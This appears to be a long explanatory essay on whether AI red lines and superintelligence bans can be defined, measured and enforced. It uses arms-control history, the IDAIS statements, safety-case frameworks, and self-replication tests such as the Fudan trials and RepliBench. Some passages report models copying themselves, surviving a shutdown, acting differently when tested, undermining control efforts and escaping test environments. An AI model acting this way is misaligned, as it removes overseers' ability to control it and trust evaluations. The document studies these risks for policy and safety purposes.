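# AI red lines and superintelligence bans: can a forbidden capability or outcome be defined, measured and enforced?

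## Banning an input, a use, a capability or an outcome

An AI red line is a limit on building or using artificial intelligence that, according to its proponents, nobody should cross whatever the benefit. The phrase comes from diplomacy, where governments have used it since the 1970s for a limit that another state risks punishment for crossing. Scientists and campaigners began applying it to AI in the 2020s. The IDAIS red lines of 2024, which Chinese and Western scientists drew up together, prohibit, among other things, a system that copies itself unaided. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence, which is roughly AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Companies have red lines too. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that the head of OpenAI told his staff he would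 hold to the same limits as Anthropic, which rule out AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons.

These limits share a name but restrict different things. Sam Altman's limits cover what customers do with an existing system. A ban on superintelligence forbids a machine with a certain level of ability, however it is used, and a demand that humans never lose control of AI concerns a state of the world. The last two are outcome-defined demands, which name a forbidden ability or result but leave open which acts or inputs must be controlled to prevent it. Whether such a demand can work as law depends a good deal on how those acts or inputs are specified.

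### Four objects of a ban

A legislature worried that AI will help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, could ban an input, a use, a capability or an outcome. Inspectors would have to look in a different place to enforce each ban.

Inspectors can check a limit on inputs at a data centre. The limited input is usually specialised chips or training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Suppose 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, ran for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run used 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The inspector can check that figure against the size of the model and its training data. Training a standard language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside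 the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 350 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore also needs about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the two figures disagree, the developer should have to explain the difference. But compute doesn't measure what a model has learned about biology. A large model that has never processed a virology paper counts the same as one trained on thousands of them, and a small model trained on viral genomes might fall below the limit.

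If the law forbids a use, inspectors have to read chat logs and orders for synthetic DNA to work out what a particular person was trying to do. The system's ability hardly matters, because the same answer about growing a virus is innocent in a vaccine laboratory and criminal in a weapons project. Much of this is already law, since the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its member states to develop biological weapons with any tool. But inspectors have nothing to find until somebody has started, which may be too late if the pathogen is contagious.

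A ban on a capability moves the check earlier. It forbids the developer to build, or to release, a system able to give a novice serious help towards a weapon, even if nobody ever asks for that help. The inspector needs access to the system and a way to test it. One such test measures uplift, which is how much more people achieve with the AI system than with the other means available to them. In a hypothetical trial, 50 volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task with the system, and another 50 attempt it with only textbooks and the internet. If 15 succeed in the first group and 6 in the second, the uplift is 18 percentage points, but with groups that small the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points to about 34. Two honest inspectors could therefore disagree about whether the same results show that the system crossed the line. They would also have to decide whether an uplift of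 18 points on a harmless task amounts to "serious help" with a weapon.

Finally, the law could forbid the outcome by requiring that AI never contribute to a mass-casualty epidemic. Before an epidemic, inspectors would have no breach to find, although any laboratory, model or user might matter. Afterwards there would be plenty of evidence, but it would come too late to prevent the harm. Enforcing the ban in time therefore requires turning it into restrictions on inputs, uses or capabilities.

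Starting from the outcome still has some advantages. A developer can comply with a compute limit and still cause the disaster it was meant to prevent, in a way the drafters didn't foresee. The outcome is also what people care about, and they can agree on it long before they agree on any number. These seem to be good reasons to state the outcome as a treaty's purpose, but much weaker reasons for leaving out specific rules.

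### The nuclear freeze

Campaigners against nuclear weapons faced this choice in the late 1970s, when American peace groups were urging the United States alone to stop producing them. Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher, told the groups that a halt by both the United States and the Soviet Union would win over most Americans. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she began drafting the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in late December 1979. The campaign published it in 1980.

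Everyone involved wanted to avoid nuclear war, but Forsberg's Call restricted specific objects and acts rather than banning nuclear war itself. Feiveson and Frank von Hippel, in a 1983 article in *Physics Today*, quoted its demand for a mutual freeze on the "testing, production and deployment" of nuclear weapons, and of missiles and new aircraft designed primarily to deliver them. Some of these can be observed, since a warhead test shakes the ground and a satellite can photograph a missile silo. The freeze still required some judgement, because many aircraft can carry either conventional or nuclear bombs and somebody has to decide what a plane is "primarily" for.

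Opponents of the freeze objected that it would be hard to verify, meaning that another party would struggle to check that it was being kept. President Reagan said in March 1983 that it would be "virtually impossible to verify". Supporters answered that a complete stop is easier to check than a ceiling, because an inspector must count every missile to enforce a ceiling of 1,000, whereas under a freeze a single new one is a violation. Which side was right depended on the act being banned. Tests and deployments are hard to hide, but production happens inside factories, and the proposal was weakest on warhead production. *A perilous sense of security*, an essay on the American weapons programmes of the period, also warned that the small size of the new weapons would make them harder to verify by "national means", that is, by satellites and other instruments that a state operates without the other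 side's help.

The two governments never signed a freeze, so nobody knows how well verification would have worked, but the proposal's wording is still a useful standard. Inspectors can count chips and data centres, much as they could have counted Forsberg's missiles. But a trained model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes, and a satellite photograph of the building will not show what the model can do.

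### What a system can do, and what stands in for it

An AI system's capability is what it can do when someone tries to get it to do it, while its tendency is what it does in ordinary use. A chatbot that refuses 99 out of 100 questions about pathogens has a low tendency to help with weapons. It may still be highly capable of helping, and a user with access to the underlying model may be able to train the refusals away. Bans on capability target what a system could be made to do, so evidence that it behaves well in ordinary use does not show that it complies.

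A capability evaluation tests whether a system can do something, and its result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most the system can do. They may reword the question, supply tools, train the model further or let it try again. If a system solves a problem on 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. A tester who allowed only one attempt would probably report that the system cannot do the task. A success therefore proves that the system has the capability, but a failure shows only that this much effort did not bring it out. This is a problem for a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a ban or a duty begins, because developers will mostly want to show that their systems are below it.

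When regulators can't easily measure the thing that concerns them, they use a proxy that is easier to measure. The long dispute over Iran's nuclear programme is an example. Hymans and Gratias, two political scientists, compared President Obama's red line, "no Iranian nuclear weapon", with Prime Minister Netanyahu's, "no Iranian nuclear weapons capability". They argue that Netanyahu's version implicitly treats a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium as essentially equivalent to a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency sets that quantity at 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope uranium-235. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they have no comparable way to measure a team's skill at turning it into a working device.

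Lebovic's *Red Lines and Green Lights* (2016) makes the broader criticism that American policymakers preferred tangible indicators and so neglected the other government's intentions. This is a fair criticism of how they used the indicators, but it is still reasonable to monitor centrifuges, because they take years to build while intentions can change quickly.

Like uranium in nuclear policy, training compute is a proxy that people can measure but that tracks the danger only loosely. Scores on standard tests are another such proxy. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Smokey, this is not 'Nam* objects that there is a very large gap between acing such tests and posing the kind of danger that a red line should mark. This is only a forum comment, but it identifies the problem that a proxy chosen for convenience can trigger a red line years too early, or too late.

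### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, where the lawmaker decides in advance what counts as a breach, from standards, where a judge decides afterwards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard that a judge applies by considering the weather and the road. A rule is easy to apply but also easy to game, and it catches some harmless drivers while missing some dangerous ones. A standard can cover conduct that nobody foresaw, but people may not know whether they have broken it until a court decides, and the decision depends a good deal on who the judges are.

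A ban on an input, a use, a capability or an outcome can be written as a rule or as a standard. "No training run above 10^26 FLOP" is a rule about an input. "No system that could seriously help a novice make a weapon" is a standard about a capability, and a lawmaker could turn it into a rule by naming a test and a pass mark. Calls to ban an outcome are nearly always worded as standards.

Diplomats use both forms. Brewer and Miller's *A Redline for Iran?* reports that in 2021 President Biden promised Iran would "never get a nuclear weapon on my watch", while his envoy Robert Malley warned against nuclear advances that got "too close for comfort". Malley's phrase is an almost pure standard. The opposite would be a numerical limit, such as enrichment to 90%, the usual level for weapons. Tandler's *The Thin Red Line* (2012) points out that a line at 90% implies tolerance of everything it leaves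 out. Some people conclude that vagueness is an advantage. *Blocking the Breakout*, from the American security think tank JINSA, recommends a "firm but not overly precise" line against Iran. This may suit a president with an air force and full discretion over when to use it, but it seems less suited to a regulator who has to convince a court, or to a company trying in good faith to obey.

### How red lines fail between states

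In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, the political scientist Dan Altman (2015) treats a crisis between states as a contest over gaps in red lines. One state sets red lines, and the other looks for a way to take what it wants without clearly crossing them. It then presents the result as a fait accompli, a gain that the first state can undo only by escalating. Earlier scholars mostly treated a crisis as a contest of resolve, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will fight.

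In this account, four weaknesses make a line especially vulnerable. One is imprecision, which lets the parties dispute where the line runs. President Obama's 2012 warning to Syria concerned "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", without specifying an amount. Israel's promise not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East was also imprecise. When American officials asked in 1968 what the word meant, Yitzhak Rabin, then ambassador in Washington, took the view that a device nobody had tested or announced would not count.

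A line may also be incomplete, meaning that it is clear but can be bypassed. A state can make bomb material by separating plutonium from reactor fuel or by enriching uranium, so a ban on plutonium separation alone leaves enrichment available. A line is unverifiable if its author cannot tell whether anyone has crossed it, as can happen with small centrifuge plants, which are easy to conceal. A line may be arbitrary, drawn at a point where little changes, so that a small step over it seems too trivial to punish.

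Altman tested the theory on the Berlin Blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, using declassified documents, and on a dataset of every seizure of territory by fait accompli since 1918. Two-thirds of those seizures targeted a gray area, either an island placed awkwardly between two countries or a stretch of ambiguous border. That is a large share, but it would be more informative if compared with the share of all the world's borders that are ambiguous. Altman also finds that gray areas made it easier to gain something without provoking a war, which is stronger support for the theory.

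*Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics*, a review in South Asian Voices, contends that the theory fails for those two countries because it assumes that states are reluctant to use force first, and neither India nor Pakistan has shown much reluctance. In briefing slides published by the research firm NSI (2018), Altman calls a clear declaratory policy "no panacea" and often prefers a tripwire, such as the Western troops in Berlin, whom the Soviet Union could not push aside without starting a fight. He adds that placing a tripwire can itself be a provocation.

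AI developers are not armies, and most are not trying to evade red lines, but a company that had spent billions on a model would have strong reasons to look for gaps in a rule. It might split one large training run into two smaller ones, or describe a forbidden system as something else. The weaknesses Altman identifies are reasonable places to look for such gaps.

### Five questions

Five questions bring out whether a proposed ban has these weaknesses, along with two matters that wording alone cannot settle: punishment and revision.

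1. Would two inspectors with the same evidence agree? For a count of chips they probably would. For "serious help" they might not, even with good data.

2. Can anyone see a breach before the harm? A ban on building a dangerous system is of little use if the only proof that it was dangerous is the damage.

3. What must the checker have access to? It may be electricity records, or the model itself, or the company's staff and unpublished research. Each step is more intrusive, and a government may refuse a foreign inspector what it would allow its own.

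4. What follows a breach? Enforcement is what somebody does to a party found to have broken the rule, so an answer needs both a penalty and a person or body to impose it. Manheim, writing on LessWrong, thinks red lines are great "if, and only if, they have force behind them", and that drawing more of them without it is at best unhelpful. That may be too harsh on early declarations, since treaties have to begin somewhere, but a declaration with no route to enforcement does fit his description.

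5. Who may move or lift the line? Some lines ought to move. As training methods improve, a developer can reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed limit slowly loses its grip. The power to tighten a limit is usually also the power to loosen it, however, and Manheim has an old joke about a reservoir whose managers, when the water falls to the "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign, move the sign down five feet.

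## The IDAIS red lines of 2024

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings where scientists from China and the West draft joint statements on the dangers of advanced AI. Four professors convened the first in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

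The red lines come from the second dialogue, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Twenty-four people signed them, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*. Besides the conveners, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance also signed, but nobody from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic did. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who took part, found "remarkable agreement", according to Silicon UK. On the second day the scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" in the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). That response commits the Chinese government to very little, and the statement has no legal force.

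### Five lines of different kinds

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives five lines and calls the list "non-exhaustive".

| Red line | Key wording | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | No system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | What the system can do |
| Power seeking | No "actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | What the system does |
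| Assisting weapon development | No system that would "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction"; no breach of the conventions on biological and chemical weapons | What other people can do |
| Cyberattacks | No system "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | What the system can do |
| Deception | No system "able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines | What the system can do |

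Where a red line prohibits systems that are "able to" do something, a developer could be in breach on the day training ends. The power-seeking line prohibits action, so a system that is able to gather power complies until it acts. The organisers' summary obscures this distinction by listing systems that "can" seek power among those the scientists want to prohibit. An article from the World Economic Forum (2025) makes the opposite mistake and describes replication as behaviour that a system must not engage in. An inspector can finish checking for a forbidden capability before release, but to check for forbidden behaviour she has to watch the system in use, unless she counts what it does in a simulation as behaviour.

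Testing the weapons red line means measuring how much a model helps people. A model might help an undergraduate a great deal and a professional weapons chemist not at all, so the result depends on which "actors" the tester recruits, and the signatories didn't specify any. The reference to the two conventions is also clumsy, because both treaties bind states and software cannot violate them. The sensible reading is that no system should help anyone do what the treaties prohibit.

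Deception is probably the most important of the five red lines, because if a system can mislead its testers, a clean result on any of the other four, such as replication or cyberattacks, means little. It is also the hardest to test for, since a successful deception looks the same as a pass.

The red lines don't specify the conditions under which a system counts as "able". A model on a computer with no network connection cannot copy itself to another machine, but the same model might be able to if it had internet access and a company's cloud password. The developer can comply by cutting the connection if inspectors judge the system in its actual setting, but not if they judge what the model could do after being stolen.

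The statement also doesn't specify who has to obey the red lines. Every line begins with "No AI system", and an AI system cannot pay a fine. Zeng, Guan and colleagues write about constraining both advanced AI and the "related AI actors", which seems the right correction. Yi Zeng, the first author, signed the Beijing statement.

### Hard cases

Suppose a software company lets a coding agent, an AI system that carries out long programming tasks by itself, rent cloud servers and start as many as 20 copies of itself to run tests in parallel. A manager signs the permission in January, and the agent starts 12 copies at three in the morning one day in June. A human did explicitly approve this, but five months earlier and without knowing about this particular use. Whether a human gave "assistance" is less clear, because everybody was asleep, though the company had supplied the password and was paying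 for the servers. An inspector who accepts this standing permission would seem to have to accept one for a million copies, but requiring a signature for each copy would outlaw an ordinary way of running software.

The permission may not matter, because the red line concerns what the agent is able to do. With a working password, it can start a 21st copy without approval unless the cloud account blocks it. On this reading, the company complies only if it enforces the limit of 20 in software that the agent cannot alter. That requirement is reasonable, and two inspectors could check compliance and agree. A narrower rule might forbid any system that can copy itself onto a computer its operator does not control, which is presumably closer to what worried the signatories.

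The red line on improvement leaves a gap because it prohibits creating "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities" only when this happens without human approval and assistance. An agent could write nearly all the code for its successor without crossing the red line, however fast the process runs, as long as engineers approve each step.

"Unduly" raises a separate problem, because inspectors would have to decide which gains in influence are fair. Suppose an investment fund's trading system goes from 3% to 15% of the trading in a market over a year because it predicts prices better than its rivals do. The fund has gained influence, but it is unclear whether the system has, since the profits belong to the fund. Competition law generally lets companies win a large market share with a better product but not by fixing prices. Courts needed decades of cases to draw that line, and there are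 no comparable cases for AI systems. If the trading system asks for a higher trading limit because it would earn more with one, it is doing what a good human trader would do. If it hides losses to get the limit, most people would call the gain undue. Inspectors who agreed on both of these cases could still disagree about nearly all the cases in between.

DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) suggested that developers might already have crossed some of the lines. Its example of power seeking was Microsoft's Copilot chatbot telling people to worship it. This is a weak example, because the line concerns actions and Copilot only produced text that nobody obeyed. The article's other question, how soon a coding tool could replicate or improve itself, was better.

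The cyberattack red line is hard to apply to defensive tools. For example, a bank might hire a security firm to attack its systems, and the firm's model might find a flaw in the payment software and write a program that exploits it. The bank then repairs the flaw, and nobody loses any money. But a criminal could use the same model to rob a bank, so a ban on the ability appears to cover the security firm's model too. The word "autonomously" might exempt that model if an employee has to choose every target and approve every step, but probably not if the employee types one instruction and leaves the model to do the rest.

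The threshold of "serious financial losses" is little help because the loss depends mostly on the target. A program that causes no loss on a test server might cause millions in losses on a live payment network. The signatories did not specify an amount, and to apply "equivalent harm", someone has to decide how many cancelled hospital operations equal a given financial loss.

The statement is a short declaration that two dozen people from rival countries had to agree on in two days. They knew the wording was unfinished, because they asked researchers to "operationalize these red lines prior to there being a meaningful risk" of a breach. Operationalising a red line means turning it into tests with pass marks.

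### How the signatories proposed to keep the lines

While that work went on, the signatories wanted governments to start with what they could already measure, by immediately registering models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. Each government would then know who was training what, and could stop the distribution of a dangerous model. Each country would also adopt requirements that matched a global standard, and its access to global markets would depend on whether its regulations passed an international audit. The signatories also called for multilateral institutions with enforcement powers, and for developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

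This is more of a plan than most declarations contain, and it specifies a penalty. But the audit examines a country's regulations rather than its models, so a government that has good laws but doesn't enforce them might pass. The threat of exclusion is also much stronger against a small country than against the United States or China. Each has leading developers and an enormous domestic market, and only the other could do much to punish it.

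Others tried to turn the lines into tests. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Brian Tse, head of the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, cited the five lines and proposed an international network of testers to watch for early warnings. He also wanted agreed responses for when a system crossed a threshold, such as compulsory human oversight until someone had shown it to be safe. In July 2025 Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators, along with a technical report that applied them to 18 models. The framework, described in Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), covers replication, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and uncontrolled AI research, and adds persuasion and collusion between systems. It does not list power seeking by name, which is perhaps unsurprising, since that was the only line about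 conduct and it depended on the word "unduly".

### Venice and the burden of proof

The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, was about enforcing the Beijing lines. Its central demand, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), is that developers "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that none of their systems, whether released or still in development, will cross such lines. The Beijing signatories had already put the "onus" on developers. The Venice statement added that domestic authorities would judge whether developers had met it, and described a procedure, the Safety Assurance Framework.

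The scheme begins with early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. A developer whose model falls below them does only limited testing. Above them, the developer has to submit a safety case, which the signatories define as a quantitative analysis "that would convince the scientific community" that the design is safe. Independent auditors check the developer's claims, with whatever access they need to its staff, systems and records. A government could also forbid further training or deployment until independent experts approve the case. After release, the developer keeps monitoring the system, and automatic checks shut it down if somebody runs it outside the conditions assumed in the safety case.

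The text is inconsistent about timing. One passage requires the safety case before deployment, while another would let governments require approval before further training. A check before deployment may be enough for the weapons line, because the public cannot query an unreleased model. It may be too late for the replication line, because a system could copy itself off the developer's computers before release.

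The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. A law might define "substantial" help with weapons as an uplift of at least 20 percentage points. The hypothetical trial described earlier, with 50 volunteers in each group, gave an uplift of 18 points and a confidence interval from about 2 to about 34. A regulator would need the whole interval to lie above 20 to prove a breach, while a developer would need it to lie below 20 to prove compliance. The trial meets neither requirement, so the model can be sold if the regulator has the burden of proof but must stay in the laboratory if the developer has it.

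The developer can run a bigger trial, but it may need many volunteers. Suppose the limit is a stricter 10 points and the system's true uplift is 5, so that 17% of volunteers succeed with it and 12% without. The trial would need about 380 volunteers in each group for a result of exactly 5 points to clear the limit, and about half of such trials would still fail because of random variation. This rule may therefore delay a harmless system for a long time. The argument for the rule is that the developer knows the system best and profits from it. For the same reasons, drug companies have to show that a medicine works before they sell it.

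Current practice falls between the two rules. The International AI Safety Report (2026), chaired by Bengio and written by more than 100 experts, notes that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with stronger safeguards. Under the Venice framework, they would first have had to convince an official that the safeguards would hold.

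That official would have a lot of discretion. Al-Sibai, in *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment*, complained that the Venice statement was "relatively vague" about the actual risks. It is vague partly because it uses the red lines from Beijing, which include the words "unduly" and "substantially". Whether a developer can prove that a gain in influence is not undue depends largely on who decides what the word means.

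The choice of "domestic" authorities creates another problem, because a government that sees its AI companies as national assets may be easy to convince, and a rival government has little reason to trust its judgment. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, Dong writes that a safety pledge without outside verification offers Washington "scant reassurance, however sincere it may be". Dong argues that verification can take the place of trust, as it did in Cold War arms control. The Venice signatories also saw the problem and proposed international funds for research on verification, including mechanisms built into AI chips. This research could eventually let states check each other's claims, but until then they would mostly have to rely on each other's assurances.

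The conveners think the dialogues have had some effect. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang says many governments, including China's, have used the statements as a reference when writing policy. He names no law, so his claim is hard to check.

### Can anybody give the demonstration?

An obvious objection is that developers do not know how to show what the framework requires. The Venice signatories concede much of this, writing that testing gives only "a coarse-grained understanding of a model" and cannot guarantee that an advanced system is safe. Six months earlier, in Beijing, they had listed "rigorous empirical evaluations" among the acceptable kinds of proof.

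Some arithmetic supports the later view. To show with 95% confidence that a system misbehaves on fewer than 1 task in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 tasks in a row without a failure. If the system handles 100 million tasks a day, a rate just under that limit still allows nearly 10,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Some of the best evidence for the later view comes from the International AI Safety Report, which one of the four IDAIS conveners oversaw. It found that some models can now tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. As quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), the report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world risk.

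The Beijing statement also mentions mathematical proof. A Shanghai AI Laboratory project uses it to check the code that coding agents write. This is useful, but proving that a program meets its specification does not prove that the agent that wrote it will never copy itself.

Russell accepts the objection but keeps the rule. Developers "can comply by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe", he told reporters at a briefing in 2025, according to The Verge Today. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches humans at most mental work. His reply is logically sound, since a company can always obey a rule by not building the thing, but it turns the framework into a moratorium on every model above the early-warning thresholds for which nobody can write a convincing safety case. The Venice signatories describe the framework much more mildly, saying it "builds on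 and harmonizes" the voluntary policies companies already have. A government that signed up because of that description might feel misled.

Russell compared AI companies with the builders of nuclear power plants, but the comparison only partly supports his argument. American regulators received their first full estimate of the probability of reactor accidents in 1975, when dozens of commercial plants were already running, so the industry started with much less than a quantitative safety case. But engineers understood the physics of a reactor fairly well, while the International AI Safety Report warns that even developers often cannot predict which capabilities a model will acquire.

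The objection is too strong for weaker systems. If a model still cannot copy itself after testers have given it tools, further training and hundreds of attempts, that is decent evidence that it is below the line. For a stronger system, a developer might instead show that it runs on machines from which nothing can leave, which engineers know how to audit, at least in principle. Whether this satisfies a red line against systems "able to" copy themselves depends on whether the surrounding machines count as part of the system.

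The recent record of containment is poor. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that in some incidents models got past badly secured test environments and compromised outside systems. In October 2026 the researchers, including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body to oversee containment standards and for developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with both, did not sign. He attributes the incidents mainly to engineering failures rather than to an existential risk. He may be right about the cause, but containment standards are a remedy for engineering failures, so this is an odd reason to oppose them.

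### Shanghai and London

The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai in July 2025 and focused on deception. The signatories of its statement said that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts". Concordia AI points out that the earlier statements had mostly placed such risks in the future. If the signatories were right, the time they had hoped to have for turning the deception red line into a test was over, or nearly over, 16 months after they drew the line.

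They did not declare that any system had crossed it, and their wording may not have allowed them to. Undermining a safety measure is broader than misleading people about the other red lines, and a system crosses the Beijing line only if it can mislead them "consistently". Inspectors could argue at length about whether a model that fools its testers one time in ten meets that description. Fooling them once might be enough to do the damage, if it happened during the test used to decide whether to release the model.

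The Shanghai signatories repeated the demand for safety assurance from developers and called for research on systems that are safe by design. They also asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. These new lines concern actions that AI must never take, so they are more like the 2024 line on power-seeking than the 2024 lines on ability. An action is often easier to establish than an ability, because it may leave a record in a computer's logs. But a company could build a system able to take every forbidden action and still comply until the system took one.

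A fifth dialogue, held at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, dealt with attacks that people carry out using AI. The signatories of its statement warned that, on current trends, non-state groups with limited technical skill could within a year acquire some of the cyberattack methods that only states now have, according to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They called on countries to prepare a common defence. Their warning is about who will gain this ability, and they appear to assume that AI systems will provide it, although the 2024 red line on cyberattacks was meant to prevent systems with much of it from existing.

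## Testing whether a red line has been crossed

The scientists who set the IDAIS red lines in Beijing wanted researchers to turn them into tests before any system came close to crossing one. Researchers have since tested whether models can copy themselves, carry out cyberattacks and help novices with the laboratory work involved in producing a virus. They often give a model only ten attempts at a task, so this section begins with what ten attempts can prove.

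A single success shows that a model can do a task, unless it already had the answer, but ten failures are much weaker evidence that it can't. If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails ten independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. Ten failures therefore let the tester be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 26%. The same calculation gives a limit of about 1% after 300 failures and about 0.1% after 3,000. Even 1% may be too high for something like breaking into a bank, because software can try again with almost no effort.

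The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that normally ran each task ten times for each model. Ten runs are enough to follow average scores over many tasks, but they are a weak basis for concluding that a model cannot do a particular task.

### Copying itself

In December 2024 four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai announced in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) that two AI systems had already crossed the replication line. The systems were Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion, both of which anyone can download. The researchers connected each model to a scaffold, a program that lets a model issue commands to a computer and read the results, and told the model to replicate itself "as a running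 instance on the local device". A trial was a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end and nobody had intervened.

Qwen succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and Llama in 5 of 10. Neither model ever refused. Some runs took more than 30 steps, and the models often recovered from errors. In one failed trial, the system flagged a possible conflict between two programs and shut down the one it was running on.

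These results show that the two systems could do this task, but it is much less clear that the task is what the red line forbids. The researchers had already put the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, in the folder where the model started work. They also supplied an open command line and the hardware, which in the main experiment was eight powerful chips. An ordinary script can copy a folder and start a program, and computer worms have spread by themselves since the 1980s. The models did work out the steps themselves, which is a real ability, but they didn't have to steal anything, pay for a server or hide from an owner who wanted to stop them.

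The paper's most alarming experiment has the same weakness. A system copied itself before it was shut down, and the copy survived, because the researchers, playing a "bad actor", had added code that told it to replicate when a shutdown signal arrived. This shows that a person could build a system that is hard to switch off, but it is not evidence that the model would try to survive without being told to.

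Inspectors could agree on what happened in the Fudan trials and still disagree about whether the systems crossed the line, because the IDAIS wording forbids copying "without explicit human approval and assistance". The Fudan researchers approved the copying, but nobody assisted once a trial had begun. The systems did not cross the line if a breach requires both approval and assistance to be missing, but they probably did if it is enough for one to be missing.

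The stricter reading would also make the line useless in practice, because Llama and Qwen were already on many computers by December 2024 and no government could recall them.

Pan and colleagues reasonably left out OpenAI's and Google's best models, because people can use them only through the company's servers. A "copy" would still depend on the original and would stop working if the company switched the original off. Obtaining its own weights is probably a large part of the difficulty for such a model, but the Fudan set-up assumed the model already had them.

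AISI tested the difficult parts of replication separately. Its benchmark, RepliBench (2025), divides replication into obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it and staying there. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing time from a cloud provider, using simulated services where possible. AISI cautions that a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate by itself, but a model that can do all of them might still fail to combine them.

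The Fudan group's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), defends testing the whole task instead. It argues that earlier evaluators tested only subtasks and concluded too soon that models lacked the planning and persistence to replicate. The criticism is fair, because a model may find a way around a step that the testers thought was necessary. But a whole-task test misses any obstacle that comes before its starting point, and the Fudan trials started after most of the obstacles in RepliBench.

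In early 2023 the best model succeeded on less than 5% of attempts across 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By the summer of 2025 two models succeeded on more than 60%. AISI still considered them unlikely to replicate under real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence undetected. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them.

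For the red line, the success rate on the hardest stage matters more than the average across stages. If the stages are independent, a model that passes each of four stages 60% of the time completes all four in 0.6^4, or 13%, of attempts. A model with success rates of 90%, 90%, 50% and 10% has the same 60% average but completes all four only 4% of the time. If one stage is impossible for a model, it never finishes, however well it does on the others.

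Retries, by contrast, make success more likely, because a model that can keep trying needs to succeed only once. But a simulated cloud company may let the model keep trying after a second failure, when a real one might close the account.

AISI defines self-replication as models copying themselves without an explicit prompt, but its tests, like Fudan's, explicitly give models the task. AISI reported no evidence that models attempt this spontaneously. That finding is reassuring about models' tendencies, but a developer could not use it as a defence under the IDAIS line, which concerns what a system can do.

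OpenAI, one of the leading developers, sets thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research that improves AI in its policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The policy sets no threshold for autonomous replication, the first ability listed in the IDAIS statement. It lists replication only as a subject for further study, because the company considered its account of the danger too immature for a threshold.

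### Attacking a simulated network

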